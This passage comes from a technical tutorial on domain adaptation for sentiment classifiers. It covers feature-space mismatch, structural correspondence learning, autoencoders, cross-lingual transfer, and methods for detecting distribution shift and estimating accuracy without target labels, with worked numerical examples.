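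Some labels have no counterpart in the common set. *The Super Emotion Dataset* (2025) maps several collections to six emotions, drops labels that don't fit and removes any text left without a label, so the mapping also changes the mix of texts. Annotators also don't always follow the hierarchy that a mapping relies on. Under Toxkaggle's annotation instructions, every obscene comment is also toxic, but Fortuna and colleagues found 317 comments labeled "obscene" but not "toxic".

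Öhman and Koufakou measured the effect of treating emotion labels that have the same name in different datasets as one label. Compared with training on each dataset alone, training a single shared output for each emotion lowered performance by 0.050 on GoEmotions, 0.041 on BRIGHTER and 0.007 on XED. Separate heads on a shared network recovered all of the drop on BRIGHTER and part of it on GoEmotions. Like Daumé's copies, the heads let the datasets share what they have in common and differ elsewhere. Training also skipped any label that a dataset doesn't annotate, because treating a missing label as "no" would teach the network that the emotion is absent.

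Combining datasets can be worthwhile despite such disagreements. In *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), one language model trained to follow instructions on several hate speech datasets did better than models each trained on a single dataset. An instruction can also state which definition of hate speech applies. But the paper notes that differences between guidelines can hurt performance on a dataset the model was not trained on.

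## Feature-space mismatch: when source and target are described differently

Under feature-space mismatch, the target has features that the source lacks, so the classifier gives them no weight, whereas under concept shift it gives a known word the wrong weight. The mismatch can be partial or complete. Book reviews and kitchen reviews share most of their words, but only the kitchen reviews contain the word "leaking". English and Japanese reviews share very few words. If a shop has labelled reviews but wants to predict satisfaction from product returns and calls to customer service, the source and target have no features in common. Researchers call transfer between different feature spaces heterogeneous transfer learning, and transfer within one feature space homogeneous transfer learning.

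### Is an unseen word a new feature?

How the developer encodes the reviews determines whether "leaking" is a new feature of kitchen reviews or a known feature whose frequency in book reviews is zero.

| Vocabulary | What happens to "leaking" | Resulting shift |
|---|---|---|
| A separate list for each domain | It is a feature of the target only | Feature-space mismatch |
| One list for both domains | It is 0 in every source review | Covariate shift without overlap |
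| Only words from the source | It disappears from kitchen reviews | Possibly concept shift |

The last row follows because deleting words can change how the remaining words relate to sentiment. Suppose that in the book domain, 80% of reviews whose only word on the source's list is "lovely" are positive. In the kitchen domain, half of such reviews also contain "leaking" and are negative, while 80% of the rest are positive. With "leaking" deleted, the classifier can't distinguish the two groups, and only 40% of the reviews are positive overall.

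Prettenhofer and Stein (2010), in *Cross-Lingual Adaptation using Structural Correspondence Learning*, describe two languages as non-overlapping feature spaces. But in their mathematics they use a combined vocabulary, so English and German reviews fall in different regions of a single space. They point out that most work on domain adaptation assumes either that some features behave alike in both domains or that every target input could occur in the source. Two languages meet neither condition, so linking them requires outside knowledge, such as translations.

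The classifier ignores "leaking" under all three encodings, so the choice of name doesn't affect its predictions. Importance weighting can't help under any of them, because no source review contains the word. Blitzer, Foster and Kakade tried weighting on the Amazon reviews in *Domain Adaptation with Coupled Subspaces* (2011) and saw no consistent improvement over ordinary training.

### How unseen words bias predictions

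Suppose a classifier trained on book reviews has b = 0, and a kitchen review contains six words that bear on sentiment.

| Word | Weight learned from books | Weight with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| "lovely" | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| "but" | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| "leaking" | 0 | −1.1 |
| "chipped" | 0 | −0.8 |
| "rusted" | 0 | −0.7 |
| "wobbly" | 0 | −0.6 |
| Score | +0.4 | −2.8 |
| Probability of a positive label | 60% | 6% |

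The four unseen words should add −3.2 but add nothing, so the two known words decide the label.

These errors don't cancel if people use different kinds of words for praise and complaints. Praise is often general ("great", "excellent"), while a complaint tends to name the fault. Blitzer and colleagues list ten kitchen terms that never occur in book reviews. Three of the five positive terms contain a general word of praise ("super easy", "works great" and "great product"). The negative ones include "broke", "warranty" and "mush", which would be hard to interpret from book reviews alone. Ten terms can only illustrate the difference, but a classifier that misses more complaints than praise will overestimate satisfaction.

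If a review has no known words, the constant b alone determines its label. Suppose half of 1,000 kitchen reviews are positive, and that 10% of the positive and 40% of the negative ones contain only unseen words. The classifier labels all the others correctly. It labels 70% of the reviews positive if b is slightly above zero, and 45% if b is slightly below. The value of b comes from the book reviews, which contain no information about how to label kitchen reviews made up entirely of unseen words.

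Unlike concept shift, this problem is visible in unlabelled data, because the developer can count the target words that have no weight. The developer can't tell from the count whether those words are praise or complaints.

### Structural correspondence learning

Unlabelled reviews can supply that information indirectly. Yu and Jiang (2016), in *Learning Sentence Embeddings with Auxiliary Tasks for Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, give the example "The laptop is good and goes really fast". Someone who knows that "good" is praise can guess that "fast" is praise for a laptop too, especially after seeing the two words together in many reviews.

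Blitzer, McDonald and Pereira (2006), in *Domain Adaptation with Structural Correspondence Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm. It needs labelled source data and unlabelled data from both domains:

1. Choose m pivots, which are features that occur often in both domains and behave alike in both. For reviews, "excellent" and "awful" are good candidates.
2. For each pivot, train a linear classifier to predict from the other words whether the pivot occurs in a review. The unlabelled reviews contain the answers, so nobody has to label anything.
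3. Put the weights of these m pivot predictors side by side as the columns of a matrix W, with one row per word. Compute its singular value decomposition, W = UDVᵀ, and keep the h columns of U that account for most of the variation. Transposed, they form a matrix θ.
4. Add the h new features θx to the original features x, and train the sentiment classifier on the labelled source reviews.

Two words that predict the same pivots have similar rows in W, so they contribute similarly to the new features even if they never occur in the same domain. Suppose there are two pivots and four other words.

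| Word | Occurs in | Weight for predicting "excellent" | Weight for predicting "awful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fascinating" | Books | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| "predictable" | Books | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| "sturdy" | Kitchen | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| "leaking" | Kitchen | −0.6 | +0.6 |

Every row is a multiple of (1, −1), so one new feature captures the whole table. "Fascinating" adds 0.57 to this feature, "predictable" adds −0.57, "sturdy" adds 0.42 and "leaking" adds −0.42. The labelled book reviews contain "fascinating" and "predictable", so a model can learn the feature's weight from them. If that weight is +2, "leaking" lowers a kitchen review's score by 0.85, even though no labelled review contains the word.

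The recovered weights don't have to be exact. If the method recovered only half of the missing −3.2 in the earlier example, the score would be −1.2. That corresponds to a 23% probability of a positive label, so the review would be classified correctly.

Blitzer and colleagues first tested the method on part-of-speech tagging, with the *Wall Street Journal* as the source and biomedical abstracts as the target. A tagger trained on the newspaper mislabeled "signal" as an adjective in "normal signal transduction". In other biomedical sentences, "signal" comes before "required", "from" and "for". Nouns such as "investment" and "buyouts" come before the same words in the newspaper, so these pivots link "signal" to known nouns.

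Overall accuracy rose from 87.9% to 88.9%, and accuracy on words missing from the training data rose from 68.4% to 72.0%. These words made up about 3,000 of the 13,000 test words but accounted for roughly four fifths of the improvement, as one would expect if the method works by linking new words to known ones.

### Choosing the pivots

The tagging experiments used frequent words as pivots. This works for grammar because even "the" helps identify nouns. But "the" is about equally common in praise and complaints, so words that predict it don't indicate sentiment.

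For the Amazon reviews, Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira instead chose frequent words with high mutual information with the source labels. Mutual information measures how much knowing whether a word occurs reduces uncertainty about the label:

I(w; y) = Σ P(w, y) · log₂ [P(w, y) / (P(w) · P(y))]

The sum runs over both labels and over the word's presence and absence. If "excellent" occurs in 20% of positive and 4% of negative reviews, and the labels are balanced, its mutual information is 0.047 bits. A word that occurs in 95% of both kinds of review has zero mutual information. Choosing pivots this way makes the new features mostly track sentiment instead of topic or grammar.

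The change cut the error due to adaptation by an average of 46% compared with a source-trained classifier without adaptation, so a transfer loss of 10 points would fall to 5.4. Compared with the original version of the method, which used frequent pivots, the average cut was 30%. Together, the two averages suggest that the original version would have cut the transfer loss by only about 23%. Adaptation still failed for some pairs, such as kitchen appliances to books, where it lowered accuracy.

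A word can have high mutual information with the source labels and still behave differently in the target. Cui, Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, in *A Comparative Study of Pivot Selection Strategies for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, give the example of "lightweight", which is praise for a phone and a complaint about a film. If it served as a pivot, the method would treat words that accompany it in film reviews as praise. This is concept shift in the pivot itself, which source labels can't reveal.

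Miller (2019), in *Simplified Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, measured how general the selected pivots are. Only 26 of the 100 pivots chosen from book labels were also among the 100 chosen from electronics labels. The book list included "pages" and "writing", which have little to do with electronics, and left out "never buy" and "not good". Random pivots gave 72.4% accuracy from books to electronics, compared with a published 74.4% for pivots chosen by mutual information, so the choice matters, but perhaps less than expected.

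Miller also selected pivots using the target's labels, which a developer wouldn't have, while still training the sentiment classifier only on source labels. Average accuracy over the twelve Amazon pairs rose from 79.8% to 82.1%. Accuracy for the transfer between kitchen appliances (source) and DVDs (target) rose from 75.2% to 82.8%. Poor pivots seem to have caused much of the remaining error, at least for that pair.

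Yu and Jiang found that mutual information favoured rare words and ranked "good" and "great" low, so they chose pivots with a score that gives more weight to frequency. Cui and colleagues found that selecting pivots with source labels usually worked better than using unlabelled data alone, but no rule was best for every pair of domains.

### Spectral feature alignment

Spectral feature alignment, which Pan and others introduced in 2010, also uses words common to both domains as a bridge. It clusters the other words by how often they occur with these pivot words, instead of training a predictor for each pivot. As Cui and colleagues describe it, the method builds a graph that links each domain-specific word to each domain-independent one, weighted by how often the two words occur together. It divides each link's weight by the square root of the product of the two words' total link weights,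 so that common words don't dominate, and then computes the leading eigenvectors of the resulting matrix.

Suppose "fascinating" and "sturdy" each occur 30 times with "excellent" and 10 times with "awful", while the counts are reversed for "predictable" and "leaking". The first eigenvector gives all four words the same value, because it reflects only their overall frequency. The second gives "fascinating" and "sturdy" one value, and "predictable" and "leaking" the negative of that value. The classifier uses these values as extra features, much as in structural correspondence learning.

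The original version picks domain-independent words by their low mutual information with the domain, meaning that they are about equally common in source and target. This requires no sentiment labels, but it can select words unrelated to sentiment.

### Denoising autoencoders

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress an input into a code and reconstruct the input from it. A denoising autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the original from a damaged copy. Glorot and colleagues damaged reviews by deleting each word or phrase with a fixed probability, usually 0.8 for the best results. At that rate, a review with 50 listed terms keeps 10 on average. To restore a deleted word such as "leaking", the network has to learn which surviving words tend to occur with it. Any word can therefore serve as a clue to any other, and nobody has to choose pivots.

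An autoencoder was trained on unlabelled reviews from all the domains, and a linear classifier was then trained on its codes for the labelled source reviews. The average error on the Amazon benchmark fell from 24.3% to 16.7%, compared with a published 21.3% for spectral feature alignment. The autoencoder had the lowest error in 11 of the 12 source-target pairs. Training it on all four product types worked better than training it on only the source and target, so unlabelled reviews of a third product can help.

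On the larger collection with 22 product types, the average error fell from 14.5% to 11.5% with one layer of codes and to 10.9% with three. An ordinary neural network trained only on source labels had an error of 13.9%, so most of the improvement came from learning on unlabelled reviews rather than from a more flexible classifier.

The codes made it easier for a classifier to tell product types apart, even though sentiment predictions transferred better. Glorot and colleagues suggest that the network separates information about the product from information about the opinion. Consistent with this, the features useful for identifying the product overlapped less with those useful for predicting sentiment than in the original word lists.

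Ziser and Reichart combined the autoencoder with pivots. Their network uses only a review's non-pivot words to predict which pivots occur in it. In one version, they fixed the output weights to pretrained word vectors. Since "great" and "excellent" have similar vectors, reviews that contain either word get similar codes.

### When unlabelled data are enough

Blitzer and colleagues (2011) give conditions under which a classifier trained on source labels can learn the right weights for words that appear only in the target data. First, one linear rule must predict well in both domains, which excludes concept shift. Second, in each domain, a compressed version of the inputs must keep the information that predicts the label, and the developer must be able to learn this compression from unlabelled data.

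In their example, book reviews contain "fascinating", kitchen reviews contain "works well", and both contain "don't buy". If unlabelled kitchen reviews show that "works well" and "don't buy" are opposites, the compressed version combines them into one feature. The book labels then determine the weight of "don't buy" and, through it, the weight of "works well".

Transfer is perfect, given unlimited source labels, if the shared words cover every direction in which the compressed target reviews vary. With n labelled source examples, the expected excess error, measured as squared error, is at most

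(1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂ + … + 1/λₖ) / n

Each λᵢ measures how much the source varies in one of those directions, on a scale where the target's variation is 1. With two directions and values of 1 and 0.1, the sum of 1/λᵢ is 11, compared with 2 if the source varied as much as the target, so the developer would need 5.5 times as many labels for the same bound. If the source doesn't vary at all in some direction, λᵢ is zero and the bound is useless.

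This sum has the same form as the trace in Ge and colleagues' result for covariate shift. That result doesn't cover words missing from the source, but compression handles them by linking them to words that do occur there.

Blitzer and colleagues tested both conditions by predicting star ratings. On books, a model trained on book and kitchen reviews together had a mean squared error of 1.38, compared with 1.35 for a model trained on books alone. Concept shift between these two domains therefore seems small on average, despite words like "predictable". Compression raised the error on electronics from 1.21 to 1.23.

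Their method clearly beat ordinary training on the eight pairs of domains that share little vocabulary. But its weights for new words show a risk of relying on co-occurrence. With kitchen appliances as the source and books as the target, the most negative new terms included "trite" but also "religious" and "the author". A reviewer who calls a book religious isn't necessarily complaining, so the classifier may rate religious books too low.

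### Transfer between languages

When the target reviews are in another language, the obvious remedy is to translate them into the source language and classify the translations. Translation puts the reviews in the source's feature space, but it can introduce other shifts.

Wei and Pal (2010), in *Cross Lingual Adaptation*, give the example of the Chinese word "pianyi". Chinese reviewers mostly use it to praise a low price, but Google's translator always returned "cheap", which is usually a complaint in English reviews. The weight learned from English reviews therefore has the wrong sign for the translated word, so translation has turned a missing feature into concept shift.

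A translation can also be accurate but use a different word from the one common in the other domain. Google's translator renders the German "betonen" as "emphasize", where the English reviews in one comparison used "highlight". A classifier trained on the translated German reviews learns a weight for "emphasize" but none for "highlight".

Wei and Pal used translation only to determine which pivots occur in a review and discarded all other translated words. Structural correspondence learning then linked the original Chinese words to the pivots. Accuracy was 83.5%, compared with 82.6% when they kept every translated word. The test set had only 886 reviews, so the difference is about eight reviews and could be due to chance. Adding co-occurrence counts from a search engine raised accuracy to 85.4%. For example, a query that combined "pianyi" with "good" returned 57.4 million pages, compared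 with 2.9 million for "pianyi" with "bad".

Prettenhofer and Stein needed even less translation. Each of their pivots is a pair of words, such as "excellent" and "exzellent", and counts as present if either word occurs. They chose English words with high mutual information with the sentiment labels, looked up one translation for each, and dropped pairs in which either word was rare. The rest of the method is the same as for two product types, except that the unlabelled reviews are in two languages. About 450 word pairs were enough to connect vocabularies of tens of thousands of words.

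The next table gives their average accuracies over reviews of books, DVDs and music, with English as the source language. The last column gives the accuracy of a classifier trained on labelled reviews in the target language.

| Target language | Translate, then classify | Word-pair pivots | Target-language labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 78.3% | 82.4% | 82.8% |
| French | 78.5% | 79.9% | 84.5% |
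| Japanese | 71.2% | 76.9% | 80.7% |

On average, the pivots removed 59% of the accuracy gap between translation and training on target-language labels. The German figures probably overstate how well the method works, because Prettenhofer and Stein tuned its settings on German book reviews. The method also benefited from unlabelled reviews, which the translation baseline didn't use. The comparison dates from 2010, so its translation errors don't represent those of current systems.

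A later method by Moreo Fernández, Esuli and Sebastiani handles a change of language and product at once, for example from English book reviews to German music reviews.

### Projecting word vectors

Another way to connect two vocabularies is to represent each word by a vector. In *Projecting Embeddings for Domain Adaptation*, Barnes, Klinger and Schulte im Walde (2018) adapted a method they had developed for pairs of languages. It starts with separate word vectors for source and target and learns one projection for each, so that matching words end up close together in a shared space. The adapted version matches each English word with itself across the two domains, whereas the original matched words with their translations.

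Bringing the vectors together is not enough, since projecting every word to zero would make all the distances zero. The method therefore also trains a sentiment classifier on the projected source reviews. Its objective is

α · (classification error on the source) + (1 − α) · (average squared distance between matched words)

where α is between 0 and 1. A new target word needs no match of its own, because the projection learned from the matched words applies to it too.

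Barnes and colleagues compared the method with Ziser and Reichart's network and with a faster version of the denoising autoencoder. The table gives averages over the twelve Amazon pairs and over eight pairs with Amazon reviews as the source and tweets as the target. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the positive and negative classes.

| Method | Amazon to Amazon (accuracy) | Amazon to Twitter (macro F1) |
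|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 73.1 | 59.0 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 76.0 | 49.9 |
| Autoencoder with pivots | 78.1 | 59.4 |
| Projected word vectors | 74.5 | 65.4 |

The autoencoder helped between product types but did much worse than no adaptation on tweets, so success on the Amazon benchmark doesn't carry over to more distant domains. The projected vectors did best on tweets, perhaps partly because Barnes and colleagues trained the Twitter vectors on nearly 8 million words of tweets.

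### Subwords and multilingual models

Current language models avoid most unseen words by splitting text into subwords. Their vocabularies contain common words and fragments, plus single characters or bytes for anything else, so they can encode any review. "Malfunctioning" might become "mal", "function" and "ing". If these pieces occur in the source data, the word is a new combination of known features, and the mismatch becomes ordinary covariate shift.

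Splitting words into pieces can also create concept shift. If "flawless" is split into "flaw" and "less", the piece "flaw" signals praise, although on its own it signals a complaint. Suppose a linear classifier adds up the weights of the pieces, and it has learned from other words a weight of −1.2 for "flaw" and −0.3 for "less". It would score "flawless" at −1.5, as if it were a complaint. A model that reads the pieces in order can learn the difference, but only if its training data contain "flawless" or similar words.

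Multilingual models learn a shared feature space from text in many languages. They tend to give translations similar vectors, so a classifier trained on English reviews can score German ones without a translator or a list of pivots. If words with similar vectors also express the same opinion, only the mix of inputs differs between the languages, which is covariate shift. But if "pianyi", Chinese for "inexpensive" and usually praise, lies close to "cheap", which is often a complaint in English reviews, the classifier gives it a weight with the wrong sign. The developer may not notice the error, because the reviews no longer contain unknown features.

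### Tables and sensors

Splitting words doesn't help when source and target record different things. Two software projects may measure their code in different ways, or two hospitals may order different blood tests. A motion sensor on the wrist and one in a shoe both return streams of numbers, but the same number means different things in each. Even columns with the same name can mislead. If one table lists weight in kilograms and the other in pounds, a classifier will run on both without an error message.

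If the tables share some columns, those can serve as pivots. A developer can also write each row as text, such as "returned: yes, support calls: 3", and give it to a language model. This works only if the column names are meaningful, because the model can infer little from "Sensor 17: 0.42".

Without shared columns or useful names, the developer needs examples described in both ways. Suppose some of the shop's customers have both written a review and left a record of returns and support calls. A text classifier can label their reviews, and the developer can use those labels to train a second classifier on the records alone. The second classifier can then make predictions for customers who never write reviews.

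The text classifier's errors carry over to the second classifier. Let p be the true probability that a customer with a given record is satisfied. If the text classifier recognizes 85% of positive reviews and 85% of negative ones, whatever the record, the second classifier learns 0.85p + 0.15(1 − p), or 0.15 + 0.70p. This is above 50% exactly when p is, so its labels are still right. If the text classifier instead recognizes 90% of positive reviews but only 70% of negative ones, the learned probability is 0.30 + 0.60p, which exceeds 50% when p exceeds one third. The second classifier would then label a customer with a 40% chance of being satisfied as satisfied, and more paired examples would not change that. Customers who write reviews may also differ from those who don't, so even a perfect text classifier could leave a shift between the two groups.

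## Detecting a shift and estimating accuracy without target labels

A developer who runs a source-trained classifier on unlabelled target reviews may want to know whether the inputs have changed, whether accuracy has fallen, and in which direction the errors are biased. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others.

Suppose a shop's classifier had a 10% error rate on last year's coffee machine reviews, and the shop now runs it on this year's. A new brand name, "Velora", appears in 40% of the new reviews, but the classifier has no weight for the name, and customers otherwise write as before.

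Alternatively, a software update might have broken many machines. The word "update" occurred in 10% of last year's reviews, and 90% of those were positive. It occurs in 12% of this year's reviews, and only 20% of those are positive. The classifier labels every review containing "update" as positive. It mislabels 10% of the other reviews, and half of those errors are false positives.

| | Last year | New brand name | "Update" becomes a complaint |
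|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of guessing a review's year from the word | | 70% | 51% |
| Error rate | 10% | 10% | 18.4% |
| False positives, share of all reviews | 5.5% | 5.5% | 14.0% |
| False negatives, share of all reviews | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.4% |

The brand name causes a large shift but does no harm. The change in "update" is hard to notice in the inputs but nearly doubles the error rate, and all the added errors are false positives. The balance between false positives and false negatives can also change while accuracy stays the same, which biases the estimated share of positive reviews.

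*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes input shift as an "unsigned" measure because a different scanner or stain can change how tissue images look without lowering accuracy. Accuracy falls mainly when the change moves images towards the boundary between two diagnoses.

### Testing whether the inputs have changed

A two-sample test starts from the hypothesis that both samples come from the same distribution. Its p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if that hypothesis is true. When there is no shift, raising an alarm whenever the p-value is below 0.05 gives a false alarm about 5% of the time.

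**Testing each feature.** For a numerical feature, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the share of each sample that lies below a given value, and finds the value where the two shares differ most. For a word, it is enough to compare the percentages of source and target reviews that contain it. Suppose "hilarious" occurs in 20 of 1,000 source reviews and 50 of 1,000 target reviews. The difference is 3 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.8, so the p-value is about 0.0003.

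With 5,000 terms, however, testing each at the 0.05 level would produce about 250 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so a term needs a p-value below 0.00001. "Hilarious" would have to occur in about 59 target reviews to meet that threshold.

**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).** This test compares all the features at once, using a kernel to measure how similar two reviews are:

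MMD² = (average similarity of two source reviews) + (average similarity of two target reviews) − 2 · (average similarity of a source review and a target review)

Kernel mean matching chooses weights that make this kind of distance small, whereas the test weights every review equally. If the three averages are 0.62, 0.60 and 0.58, MMD² is 0.62 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.06. To find the p-value, the developer pools the reviews, randomly assigns them to "source" and "target", and recalculates MMD², repeating the random assignment 999 times. If 4 of the 999 values are at least 0.06, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.005.

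**The domain-classifier test.** A domain classifier can supply importance weights, but here only its accuracy matters:

1. Take 1,000 source reviews and 1,000 target reviews, and set aside 500 of each.
2. Train the domain classifier on the remaining 1,000 to tell source from target.
3. Count its correct answers on the reviews set aside.
4. Compare the count with what coin flips would give.

Suppose it gets 540 of the 1,000 right. Random guessing would average 500 correct, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 · 0.5 · 0.5) ≈ 15.8. The probability of a count at least 40 away from 500 (the p-value) is about 0.012, so the test detects a shift. With only 100 reviews set aside, the same 54% accuracy would give a p-value of about 0.48.

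**Testing the classifier's outputs.** The developer can also compare the sentiment classifier's outputs on the two samples. They can use a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for each class, with the Bonferroni correction, on the predicted probabilities, or a chi-squared test on the counts of predicted labels. If the classifier labels 550 of 1,000 source reviews and 600 of 1,000 target reviews positive, the p-value is about 0.02. This test wouldn't detect the name "Velora", which doesn't affect the score. It probably wouldn't detect "update" either, because the outputs hardly change.

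### How well the tests detect shifts

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared these tests on the image collections MNIST and CIFAR-10. They altered the target data in ten ways, for example by adding noise, rotating images or removing images of one class. They also varied the strength of the changes and the number of images affected. The table shows the share of these shifts that each test detected at the 0.05 significance level for different numbers of target images.

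| Test | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel separately | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |
| MMD on codes from an untrained autoencoder | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Predicted labels | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Predicted probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |

The test on predicted probabilities worked best overall, even though its theory assumes label shift and most of the simulated shifts were of other kinds. The domain classifier did poorly with few images, partly because it needs some of them for training. Removing images of one class was among the hardest shifts to detect from predicted probabilities. The test detected it in 7% of cases with 100 images and 70% with 10,000.

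Some of the detected shifts were harmless. When the source photographs showed objects from one side and the target photographs showed them from the other, the tests found a clear difference, but accuracy didn't fall. The tests also found a shift between MNIST's standard training and test sets, which are supposed to be random samples of the same data. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰), but this didn't harm accuracy either.

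A p-value measures the evidence for a difference, not its size. With 100,000 reviews from each year, a rise in a word's frequency from 10% to 10.5% gives a p-value of about 0.0002. With samples this large, a test will almost always detect a shift, even a small one.

To judge whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the inputs that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the target and measuring accuracy on those. This takes few labels, but these are the most unusual target inputs, so accuracy on them may be much lower or higher than overall accuracy.

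They left text data for future work. In 2025, Tamang and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet definitively established the best way to detect shifts in data with many features.

### Alarms for harmful shifts only

Newer methods try to stay silent when a shift is harmless. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose D3M, which measures how far alternative versions of a model disagree with it. The last layer of their network returns a range of plausible scores for each input, from which the developer can draw many alternative sets of predictions. The method has three steps:

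1. Before deployment, draw many samples of held-out source inputs. For each sample, record the highest rate at which any alternative set disagrees with the network's main predictions.
2. Calculate the same maximum for a sample of unlabelled target inputs.
3. Raise an alarm if it is higher than, say, 90% of the maxima from the source.

The table shows how often D3M and other tests raised an alarm with 50 target inputs on three shifts known to lower accuracy: heart disease data from different hospitals, a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, and tissue slides from different hospitals. Detectron, an earlier disagreement method, requires keeping the training data and fine-tuning models during deployment.

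| Method | Heart disease | New CIFAR-10 images | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Domain classifier | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

The domain classifier performed best on the heart disease data but was nearly useless on the new CIFAR-10 images, so no test of the inputs is a safe default. D3M's results on the heart disease data had a standard deviation of 33 points between runs.

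Nguyen and colleagues also trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict whether patients would die within 14 days. The records changed in later years, but the model's performance hardly fell, and D3M raised fewer false alarms than the other methods. When they trained on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested on mixtures with increasing shares of patients from other age groups, performance fell clearly and every method raised an alarm.

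D3M assumes that harmful shifts increase disagreement among its alternative predictions. They often do when the inputs are unfamiliar, because the source data don't determine how to classify them. But "update" clearly signals praise in last year's coffee machine reviews, so the alternative predictions would all treat it as praise, and D3M would raise no alarm even if the word now signals a complaint.

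*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) studies models pretrained to make predictions from tables. It combines a measure of whether the inputs have changed with a direct estimate of the loss of accuracy. The paper found harmless shifts in data on census incomes and on hospital readmissions of diabetes patients, where an alarm based on the inputs alone would be misleading.

A shift may also come from a fault in the software that prepares the data. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, reproduce the observed change on labelled data to measure its effect on the model. For example, if a fault has started cutting reviews off after 50 words, the developer can shorten held-out source reviews in the same way and measure how much accuracy falls. A population change and a fault can look alike in the inputs, so the method models them separately.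 In tests with simulated faults, this separation generally improved estimates of both current performance and the gain from repairing the fault.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A developer may want an estimate of target accuracy rather than an alarm. The simplest estimate is the classifier's average confidence on the target reviews. Its confidence in a prediction is the probability it gives to the label it chose. If 600 reviews have a confidence of 0.95 and the other 400 have 0.70, the estimate is 85%.

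Average confidence is a correct estimate of accuracy if the classifier is calibrated on the target, but calibrating it on the source doesn't guarantee that. Suppose the coffee machine classifier is 90% confident about every review. Its average confidence is 90% in both years, which matched its accuracy last year, but this year its accuracy is 81.6%.

A variant takes the source accuracy and subtracts the drop in average confidence between source and target data. If source accuracy is 85% and average confidence falls from 93% on source data to 88% on target data, the estimate is 80%. This corrects for overconfidence that is equal in both domains, but it would still miss "update".

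Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence, which uses a cut-off:

1. On held-out source reviews, find the threshold for which the share of reviews with lower confidence equals the error rate.
2. Take the share of target reviews below the same threshold as the estimated target error.

If the source error is 10% and the least confident 10% of source reviews fall below 0.62, the threshold is 0.62. If 17% of target reviews fall below it, the estimated accuracy is 83%. The estimate is right if there are as many correct predictions below the threshold as wrong ones above it, so the reviews below the threshold don't have to be the misclassified ones. With two labels, making all the probabilities more or less extreme doesn't affect the estimate, because the reviews stay in the same order of confidence.

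Garg and colleagues proved that the method works in a simple model with one reliable feature and one misleading one. A version of this model for reviews shows why the method works and how it fails. Suppose the opinion words in a review move its score in the right direction by an amount spread evenly between 0 and 4, and a brand name moves it by 1, sometimes in the wrong direction. Confidence depends on how far the score is from zero, and the threshold is a distance of 0.5.

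| | Source | Target with more misleading brands | Target with milder opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the opinion words | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 1 |
| Reviews with a misleading brand | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| True error | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Estimated error | 10% | 20% | 20% |

When misleading brands become more common, low-confidence reviews and errors increase together. But when opinions become milder, every review with a misleading brand gets the wrong label, while half of those reviews still have scores far enough from zero to pass the threshold. The method therefore estimates 80% accuracy when the true accuracy is 60%.

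### Estimating accuracy from agreement between models

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses several models at once to estimate target accuracy. Earlier research had found that when many models are plotted by source and target accuracy, the points often lie close to a straight line. That line could be used to predict a model's target accuracy from its source accuracy, but fitting it requires target labels. Agreement, the share of inputs to which two models give the same label, can be measured without true labels, and Baek and colleagues found that it often follows almost the same line.

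The calculation first applies Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, because this makes the relationship straighter:

Φ⁻¹(target agreement) = a · Φ⁻¹(source agreement) + b

The developer fits a and b to all the pairs of models, then estimates a model's target accuracy by substituting its source accuracy for source agreement. If a = 0.9 and b = −0.3, a model with 90% source accuracy has an estimated target accuracy of about 80%. A refined version, which needs at least three models, also uses how often each model agrees with the others on the target data.

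If the points for agreement don't lie close to a line, the developer knows not to rely on the estimate. They did lie close to a line on six of the eight image datasets, and the refined estimate for those was off by less than 1.5 percentage points on average. On the other two, it was off by about 5 points, compared with 12 for the threshold method.

The method assumes that the two lines match, which Baek and colleagues observed only for neural networks. For other kinds of model, including logistic regression on image pixels, the lines had different slopes. The method may therefore not work for a linear classifier that adds up word weights.

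The lines can also differ when all the models make the same mistake. Networks trained on last year's coffee machine reviews would all label "update" reviews positive. Two networks that agreed on 92% of last year's reviews would still agree on about 92% of this year's, so the estimate for a network with 90% accuracy last year would stay near 90%, although its true accuracy this year would be 81.6%. The agreement points would still lie on a nearly straight line, so the check wouldn't reveal the error.

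Pretrained language models pose a similar problem, because copies fine-tuned from one model tend to make the same mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compared three ways of making the copies differ: shuffling the training data, training each copy on a different tenth of it, and starting the final layer from different random weights. Only different starting weights reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. For questions about Amazon reviews, the estimation error was 6.3% with different starting weights, 10.3% with shuffling and 16.2% with different data. Using several pretrained models instead of one also worked on the language tasks.

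### Errors of estimation on text

The next table shows the average errors of these estimates on text. The first two rows come from Garg and colleagues, who used a small language model calibrated on the source and measured errors in percentage points. The other rows come from the 2024 paper on agreement. They cover language models of several sizes and give errors as a percentage of the true score.

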